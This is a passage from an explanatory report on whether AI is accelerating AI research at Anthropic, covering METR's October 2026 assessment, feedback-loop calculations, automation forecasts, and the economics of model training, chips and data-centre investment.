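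The formula provides a check on the self-reports. A true uplift of four in March 2026 would have made research 2.1 times as fast, but Anthropic wrote in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In February, before Mythos Preview, its chief executive Dario Amodei had put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%. An uplift of 12 in October would make research almost four times as fast, but METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The comparison is rough because AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period and the exponents are guesses, but it suggests that the self-reports are too high or that the formula understates how much compute limits research.

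Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the March figure would mean if taken literally. Anthropic's AI would help the company as much as enabling its technical staff to do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. If that were true, according to the article, powerful AI would probably arrive much sooner.

### Can AI judge what to try next?

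Anthropic compared human and AI research decisions using real Claude Code sessions from early 2026. In 129 of these sessions, a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Claude models were given only the work up to the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

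These moments were chosen because the human decision had room for improvement. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time on the first type of decision and 20% on the second, it would beat researchers more than half the time overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were of the first type. The results therefore show clear progress between models, but they don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

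Researchers would not benefit from always following a model with this record. It could still be useful as a second opinion if they could recognise its better suggestions and ignore the rest, but the comparison did not test whether they can.

### Research with little human help

AI has done best on research tasks where someone else sets the goal and progress is easy to score. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original program is, so comparing them between models and with people is more informative than the 52-times figure alone.

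In April 2026, Anthropic also published a test in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in compute, or $22.50 an hour. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

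Whether an agent is a good investment depends on its cost as well as its ability. An agent that matches a researcher's result may be a bad investment if it uses ten times as much compute, and one that achieves less may be worthwhile if it is very cheap. In a July 2026 survey for METR, Tom Cunningham reviewed measures that compare agents with people as spending on a problem increases. The NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest mentioned earlier, suits these measures because it has a single clear score and METR has classified which improvements came from people and which from agents.

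Suppose, for example, that an agent could cut the training time by 5% for $1,000 but by only 6% for $100,000. An engineer might need $10,000 for the same 5% but could reach 15% for $100,000. The agent is then the better choice up to a budget of a little over $10,000, above which the engineer does better. That crossover point is the agent's expenditure horizon, a counterpart in dollars to METR's time horizon. The agents' small contributions to the contest so far are consistent with this pattern. A company with thousands of small problems could still gain a lot from agents with a low expenditure horizon, but it would need people for its few large ones.

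## Has AI progress sped up, and can it now sustain itself?

If AI makes research faster, a company's new models should improve faster than its earlier ones did. Comparing the two rates is a way to check claims of higher productivity without asking staff what they would have achieved without AI. METR tried this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work METR did at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

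The growth models need many quantities that outsiders have to guess, but METR could see most of them. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, and spending on inference for AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

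The main measure of progress was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the other evidence as well, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

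The result depends partly on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The technical report for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. As thezvi points out, one could still argue from public models alone that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including the internal models makes that argument harder to defend.

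METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. The simplest reading is that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. AI helps mostly as an assistant. It can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

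METR also found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the strictest bottlenecks, but METR isn't confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also covers only one year, and experimental compute could still become a severe constraint later, once AI had multiplied the research workforce a thousandfold.

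### How firm is the doubling?

The estimate of 1.9 depends a good deal on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. For the first explanation to bring 1.9 down to 1.4, the earlier pace would have to be about 36% higher than recorded.

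Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but notes that it may not carry over to more complex real-world work. Developers can train models more easily on tasks that a program can grade, so scores on these tasks could accelerate while the models' research judgement improved at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this gap between narrow and broad capabilities.

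The errors could also go the other way. METR says it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, and to cases where the index grew more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Many of the benchmarks are close to saturation.

People outside the two organisations cannot resolve these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions removed estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts from METR's report of about 100 pages. These are among the figures economists most need to calculate whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict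 reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

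The company had already given a more cautious answer in its August 2026 risk report. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident in this because its tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that METR read. The central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just under 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

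Anthropic's August statement and METR's November finding conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR's estimate of AI's contribution, 1.7-fold, is also below two. But the difference between "just below two" and "about two" matters in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

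### The trend across all companies

Public data also show an acceleration, but an earlier one. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tested four measures of progress since 2023, and three showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI does not settle on a precise growth rate.

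AI assistance probably did not cause this earlier acceleration, which began almost a year before Claude Code came out. AI also still slowed developers down in METR's first trial. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Progress across the industry therefore nearly doubled in speed when people found a better way to train models, so a doubling at one company is not on its own a sign that AI is improving itself.

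METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so most of it falls after the acceleration that Epoch AI found. The 1.9-fold speed-up is therefore probably a separate acceleration, unless Anthropic benefited from the new methods later than its competitors did. That delay would also explain an unusually slow earlier period.

### Faster progress with growing inputs

Anthropic's progress has sped up, but its outside inputs were growing too, so the speed-up alone does not show that the acceleration could sustain itself. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year. Sales partly fund such growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

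This difficulty remains even though METR ruled out *faster growth* in training compute as the cause, because training compute may still have grown at its old pace. Progress that AI causes can also depend on outside inputs. If Anthropic runs ten times as many research agents as a year ago, it needs chips to run them, and it would have to keep adding more to repeat the gain.

Even a large improvement in AI tools may speed up progress only for a while. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, with λ and β both at 0.5 in Jones's equation. Better AI tools then suddenly quadruple research effort, on top of its usual growth. The pace of algorithmic progress doubles immediately. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace falls to 1.4 times the old one after one year and 1.2 times after two. Someone who measured progress in the first months would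 see a doubling much like Anthropic's, even though this acceleration cannot sustain itself.

The pace of AI progress would stay high only if AI kept adding to research effort, and it would keep rising only if each gain in capability added enough to that effort. To tell whether these conditions hold, we need to know how much research effort rises with each gain in capability, which a single measurement of speed can't show.

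### A threshold of 15% per ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues estimated this threshold in September 2026. They rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, derived earlier, into a product of three terms:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The last term measures efficiency in natural logarithms. A regression on Epoch AI's data puts it at about 6.5, or 4.5 points per doubling (6.5 × ln(2) ≈ 4.5). For the return to research, they use their estimate of one.

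With these values, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. To keep progress from slowing down, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, so a full point must raise it by about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual effect of one point is the least certain part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that range, the gain per point was ln(4)/16, or about 9%. That is well below 15%, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research considers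 a true fourfold gain very unlikely.

The table shows how the result changes with the return to research. The last two columns give the strength of the loop under the fourfold uplift and Kwa's lower estimate of 2.5. The strength must exceed one for progress to sustain itself.

| Return to research | Gain in effort needed per point | Total gain needed over 16 points | Loop strength at fourfold uplift | Loop strength at 2.5-fold uplift |
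|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 137-fold | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.4-fold | 1.13 | 0.74 |

The fourfold uplift would already be enough if the return were two, which is close to what the fastest published estimate of algorithmic progress implies, but no plausible uplift would be enough if the return were 0.5. All three values are within the range that Eth and Davidson consider likely with fixed hardware, so the calculation can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration without a much better estimate of the return.

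The result is also uncertain in ways that the table doesn't show. Making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort by less than a factor of four, because research also requires experimental compute. With Greenblatt's rough exponent of 0.55, the gain per point falls from 9% to 5%. The value of 6.5 may also be too high, because it comes from the effect of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that better algorithms may have a smaller effect on capability when training compute stays fixed.

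On the other hand, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have contributed much more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak now but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will soon be strong enough. The calculation also leaves out the loops through revenue and chip purchases.

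### A second estimate from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain per point that doesn't rely on self-reported productivity. They treat a more capable model as equivalent to running more copies of the old one. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one more ECI point is equivalent to running about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on inference compute for research.

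If inference takes 10% of the budget, one point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold at a return of one, inference would have to take about half of the budget even at the more favourable end of the range. At the less favourable end, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

So the result depends on a number that the companies do not disclose. OpenAI's report of a 100-fold increase does not reveal it. The trade-off estimates are also old and combine two studies that used different tasks and model generations. Spending shares may be a poor guide while the best use of agents changes every few months.

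### Do the newer data change the verdict?

Two important pieces of evidence appeared after the September calculation. First, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive, up from about six times with Mythos 5. A 12-fold uplift would meet the threshold of 15% per point only if the new model scored at most 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Opus 4.8 already scores 16 points more, and the new model is more capable than Opus 4.8. The average gain per point is therefore below the threshold even if we take the staff's estimates literally.

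The most recent gain may meet the condition. A doubling in uplift from 6 to 12 would do so if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart, but neither the gap nor the true uplift is public. Exaggeration affects this comparison less than it affects the average, as long as staff overestimate the uplift from both models by the same factor.

The other new evidence is METR's measurement of the pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has long grown four- to fivefold a year. If compute kept growing at that rate, the acceleration had to come entirely from algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast for AI to make the index rise 1.7 times as fast.

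This required 2.7 times as much research effort if λ = 1, and about seven times as much if λ = 0.5. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 6% or 12% per point. These rough figures would be lower if we counted all the points that Anthropic's newest models have gained, and higher if we allowed for faster progress reaching harder ideas sooner. They are still close to the 9% from staff estimates, which are a different kind of evidence.

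The feedback loop therefore looks stronger in the newer data than it did in September, but the data don't show that AI progress can now sustain its own acceleration. The average gain is still too small if the return to research is one, although most of these estimates are close to or above the 8% required if the return is two.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a science fiction author who also writes about the future of technology, is more doubtful. In a guest post on economist Noah Smith's blog, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself.

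In the September calculation, the loop is only 1.8 times too weak. If it were five to ten times too weak at the same return, each ECI point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, or about 30% to 60% in total over 16 points. That is far less than the fourfold gain that staff reported. The spending calculation gives the same range if research inference takes a tenth of the budget. Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable if AI still contributes little to total research effort, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's guess that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

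Naam also draws on OpenAI's internal data. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they completed 80% of the time took people roughly 15 minutes, and this figure was about the same in July as over the whole period from January. On METR's benchmark, the equivalent figure for Mythos Preview was three hours. Extrapolating from ECI scores suggests about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the length found in OpenAI's internal data.

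The comparison is imperfect, as Naam acknowledges, because the tasks differ. Researchers may also give better models harder work, which would keep the success rate flat even as the models improved. But the gap is large enough to suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how long AI can do research on its own. The gap is less informative about the speed-up that METR measured, most of which came from AI working alongside people.

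### Forecasts of full automation

Other observers expect AI to take over the research soon. After METR published its report, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on Claude's role in its research. His projection, quoted by thezvi, is that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Jack Clark forecasts a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

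Forecasters were more cautious in a 2025 pilot study that METR describes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. One question was about effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report the median answers of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests).

| Forecast | Made in | By when | Probability |
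|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows three times as fast (experts) | August 2025 | 2029 | 20% |
| Effective compute grows three times as fast (superforecasters) | August 2025 | 2029 | 8% |
| AI could build its own successor without people (Clark) | May 2026 | End of 2028 | 60% |
| AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research (Todd) | November 2026 | End of 2027 | "Plausibly" |

These percentages differ partly because the forecasts are about different events. AI could become able to build a successor without tripling the speed of progress, for example because experiments take too long.

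METR's new measurement can be compared fairly directly with its 2025 question, because the ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points each time effective compute doubles. An index that rises 1.9 times as fast therefore implies that effective compute is growing about 1.9 times as fast. By October 2026, Anthropic may have been almost halfway from the old pace to the threefold pace that forecasters thought unlikely before 2029. The top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, is close to three. However, the question was not about a single company, and the figure for all developers, 1.4, is much further from three. Some well-informed people still expected less. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

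Naam and those who expect full automation by 2027 or 2028 disagree partly about how to read the same kind of data. Naam notes that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks in Anthropic's published figures, but that the company reported no tasks that AI completed entirely on its own. Todd looks at how quickly AI's role is growing and assumes this growth will continue. That assumption is questionable for the last part of the work, since the tasks people still do are probably the hardest to hand over. But AI's role has grown since 2025, so it is also risky to treat the current level as a limit.

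The disagreement is also about what happens after full automation. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but he thinks ideas will keep getting harder to find and that runaway acceleration would require a major conceptual breakthrough. So Todd and Clark could be right about the date even if Naam is right that no explosion follows. In terms of Jones's equation, Todd and Clark are forecasting when AI can supply all of the research effort, while Naam's doubts are mostly about whether the return to research will be high enough afterwards.

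Early dates also assume that companies remain free to move as fast as they can. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12, in the middle of METR's assessment, calling on the industry to slow down. Local opposition is already affecting the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

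## How does faster model improvement change the case for investing?

A company pays to train a model before any customer uses it, and earns the money back only while customers prefer that model to the alternatives. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace of improvement. If the whole industry did the same, companies might have only half as long to earn back the cost of each new model.

### Models lose value sooner

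Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model that then earns $100 million a month, after the cost of serving customers. The company needs ten months to break even. If customers keep paying for 18 months, it earns $1.8 billion, for a profit of $800 million. If a better model replaces the company's model after nine months, it earns $900 million and loses $100 million.

The research that shortens a model's life can also make the next model cheaper to train. If the company could train equally profitable models for $500 million, it would gain $400 million on each nine-month model, and two in a row would earn the same $800 million as before. Faster progress therefore hurts a company only if its models' lives shrink faster than its training costs. This is a real risk because companies tend to use better methods to train stronger models rather than to save money.

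*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) explains how a model can lose value even if it doesn't change. In the paper's theory, customers compare capability and price. If prices are equal, each company's market share is proportional to its capability raised to a power θ, which measures how much customers care about capability. (This θ is unrelated to the one in Jones's equation.) With three equal companies and θ = 2, if one company doubles its capability, the share of each of the other two falls from 33% to 17%.

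For a company that is level with the best but stops improving, the rate at which its model loses value is roughly

baseline + g × [1 + θ × (1 − 1/N)]

where g is the growth rate of the best available technology and N is the number of companies. With three companies and θ = 2, each 1% of progress at the frontier costs the idle company about 2.3% of its model's value. If the frontier moves twice as fast, this part of the loss doubles. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

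Share prices gave a rough illustration in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) reports that shares in Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, fell 35% in two days. Until then, Z.ai had the highest-scoring open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Shares in MiniMax fell 17%, but those of Alibaba, which has large businesses outside AI, fell less than 1%. Renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares also affected markets on those days, so Taboga doesn't attribute the losses to Kimi K3 alone.

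### A lead that compounds

Spending early makes more sense if the best model also speeds up its owner's research, because the owner's lead in ability can then grow even if its lead in time stays constant.

A scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how faster model improvement changes the case for investing, because the same delay leaves a follower further behind as progress speeds up. The scenario starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the distance between those levels takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about three. A follower that repeats the leader's path six months later is behind by 19% of the total distance after 12 months and by 71% after 18 months.

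User feedback can also widen a company's lead. In Zhang and Zhang's theory, a better model attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further. If the company learns from new data faster than old data loses its value, a small early advantage grows until one company dominates.

Gan also calculates how much a company gains by arriving first, using a model in which three companies compete and half of the commercial prize depends on when each arrives. A company that arrives one month before two equal rivals raises its expected payoff by about 2.5%, while receiving the same money a month earlier adds only 0.25%. However, Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to use half of their compute for research. The 2.5% therefore reflects how strong the contest must be to explain that choice, and is not independent evidence that companies face one that strong.

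A race can also happen without compounding. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies that advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, but going further risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. While the risk is low compared with the extra profit, each company keeps going regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too.

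Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a slowdown if their competitors joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. So a company's managers may spend heavily only because they think they would lose more by dropping out of the race, not because they think the whole industry gains from it.

### Copying and waiting

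The argument for spending early is much weaker if rivals can catch up cheaply. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers of smaller open-weight models have matched expensive proprietary ones, often in less than a year. In the example above, a rival that caught up after eight months and took the customers would leave the first company $200 million short.

Rivals can try to catch up with a leader by reading published research, hiring the leader's staff, or training on its model's answers (distillation). Taboga considers it unsettled how well distillation works and what it costs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* adds that developers that spend less eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, because the leader can't improve past that limit. A lead should therefore last longest in work where customers still notice when a model is more capable.

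Compute is harder to copy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods that all developers share improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. It concludes that a company is unlikely to stay ahead for long without rapidly growing compute. But it finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Evidently, private methods can be very valuable, and rivals haven't copied all of them.

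A leader that is six months ahead can't safely pause for six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. The second period depends on how quickly knowledge spreads to the follower.

Waiting for costs to fall can also increase profit. Suppose the $1 billion model would earn only $60 million a month, and that rivals will make it obsolete 18 months from now whenever the company trains it. Training it today would gain the company $80 million. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training the same model in six months would cost $577 million. The model would then have only 12 months to earn money, but the gain would be $143 million. If it earned $100 million a month instead, waiting would reduce the gain from $800 million to $623 million. Companies should therefore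 train their most profitable models quickly, but can delay the others.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a similar choice for businesses that adopt AI. The case for starting early is stronger when a system installed today can benefit from later improvements. A business that can easily swap in a new model loses little, while one that would have to rebuild everything has more reason to wait. The same reasoning suggests that AI companies risk less by buying chips early than by training models early, since new algorithms can run on old chips but do little for a finished model.

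### Do better algorithms reduce the demand for chips?

If a new algorithm halves the compute each task needs, customers could do the same work with half the chips. But the work also becomes cheaper, so they will want more of it. The net effect on chip demand depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. The table assumes that the price per task also falls by half.

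| Price elasticity | Use of AI after the price halves | Change in chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.4 times | −29% |
| −1 | 2 times | None |
| −1.5 | 2.8 times | +41% |

The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises its total use. Zhang and Zhang expect this to happen in AI because customers respond to lower prices by changing how they use models. A business that used to ask a model for one quick answer might let an agent reason for longer, use tools and check its work, which takes many more tokens per task.

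Investors feared the opposite in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek said training R1's base model cost $5.6 million, while outside estimates for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were $79 million and $170 million.

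Between the close of trading on January 24 and January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. The S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, fell only 1.5%. Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about how many chips AI requires. If developers could build a leading model so cheaply, forecasts of chip sales were too high. Among the largest chip buyers, Meta gained 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, but Alphabet lost 4.2%.

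The $5.6 million was a poor basis for such a forecast. It left out earlier research and experiments, which take most of the compute at the developers that have disclosed figures. The number also came from DeepSeek itself, and later analyses questioned it.

Demand for AI chips did not decline in the following 18 months, according to Taboga. People used open-weight models much more, but their use of proprietary models grew too. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta will be nearly three times as high in 2026 as it was in 2024. This is consistent with elastic demand but doesn't prove it. Models also became more capable and the companies were competing with each other, and either could have raised demand for chips even if more efficient algorithms on their own would have reduced it.

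Todd writes that the price of compute used to fall by about 30% a year but, as of the spring of 2026, had risen by 30% in four months. Todd estimates that one H100 chip, which rents for around $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI became as good as a person working remotely, and chips were still scarce, employers might bid the rent up towards an office worker's wage of about $50 an hour. Better algorithms would then make each chip far more valuable.

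### How long does a chip last?

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, and critics of the AI boom think companies often assume too many years. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it expects them to last three, it records $20 billion a year, so its reported profit is $10 billion lower in each of the first three years. The company spends the same cash either way. But if it assumes six years and the chips become worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $30 billion at once.

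In *I've done some sums and concluded many AI investors could lose their shirts*, the economist John FitzGerald (2026) cites studies that estimate data-centre chips last three to six years. Buildings and electrical equipment last longer, but chips are the largest part of a data centre's cost. Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* contrasts the chips with railway track, which lasts for decades.

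The disagreement is mostly about future rental prices, because a chip that still works may no longer earn enough to be worth running. If rents fall by 30% a year, a chip earns about three quarters of its six-year income in the first three years. Spreading its cost evenly over six years would record only half the cost by then, which is too slow. If rents stay constant, six years is reasonable as long as the chip keeps working. Faster AI progress could raise rents on old chips if better algorithms get more work out of them, or lower rents if better chips make them obsolete.

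*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) accepts that AI servers may have short economic lives but considers the worry about returns and accounting largely overstated. It adds that if demand for computing has risen permanently, companies will have to keep replacing chips rapidly. Much of today's spending would then be a running cost rather than a one-time investment.

Short asset lives are most dangerous for companies that borrow or sign long contracts. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to the Hindustan Times, and will need many generations of models to pay for that. If a lender finances 80% of a data centre, a 10% fall in the centre's value wipes out half of the owner's stake. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) describes a critic of data-centre lending who had warned that the collateral was losing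 value and that a lot of debt would soon fall due. Six months later, the critic was less worried about the due dates because developers had begun issuing bonds, but the mismatch between the assets and the debts remained.

### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that the four largest buyers' capital spending totaled more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table shows their forecasts for all of 2026.

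| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compares such spending with US GDP. It rose from 0.3% of GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and analysts' forecasts imply about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast*.

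Spending on AI research can't keep growing at the current rate for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. If it started at 3% of US GDP in 2027 and grew 84% a year while the economy grew 5%, it would exceed all of US GDP by 2034. Cunningham and colleagues call this problem "running out of GDP" and credit the argument to forthcoming work by Basil Halperin, one of their co-authors.

Analysts already expect the share to level off. If spending grew only as fast as the economy and compute became 30% cheaper each year, the compute that companies buy would grow about 1.5-fold a year, well below the recent 3.3-fold growth in AI computing capacity. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a speaker expects the fivefold yearly growth in compute to slow within two years and thinks it may already have started to.

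Financing may limit AI investment much sooner than GDP does. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). Fortune's *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion of investment worldwide through 2028, about half of which would need outside money. When Alphabet raised its spending forecast in July 2026, its shares fell more than 7% despite a record profit, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

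Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will prefer to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute in tenfold steps, so they can check the returns on each step before committing more. If each step takes two years, compute can grow about 3.2-fold a year. If larger projects lengthen each step to three years, the rate falls to about 2.2-fold.

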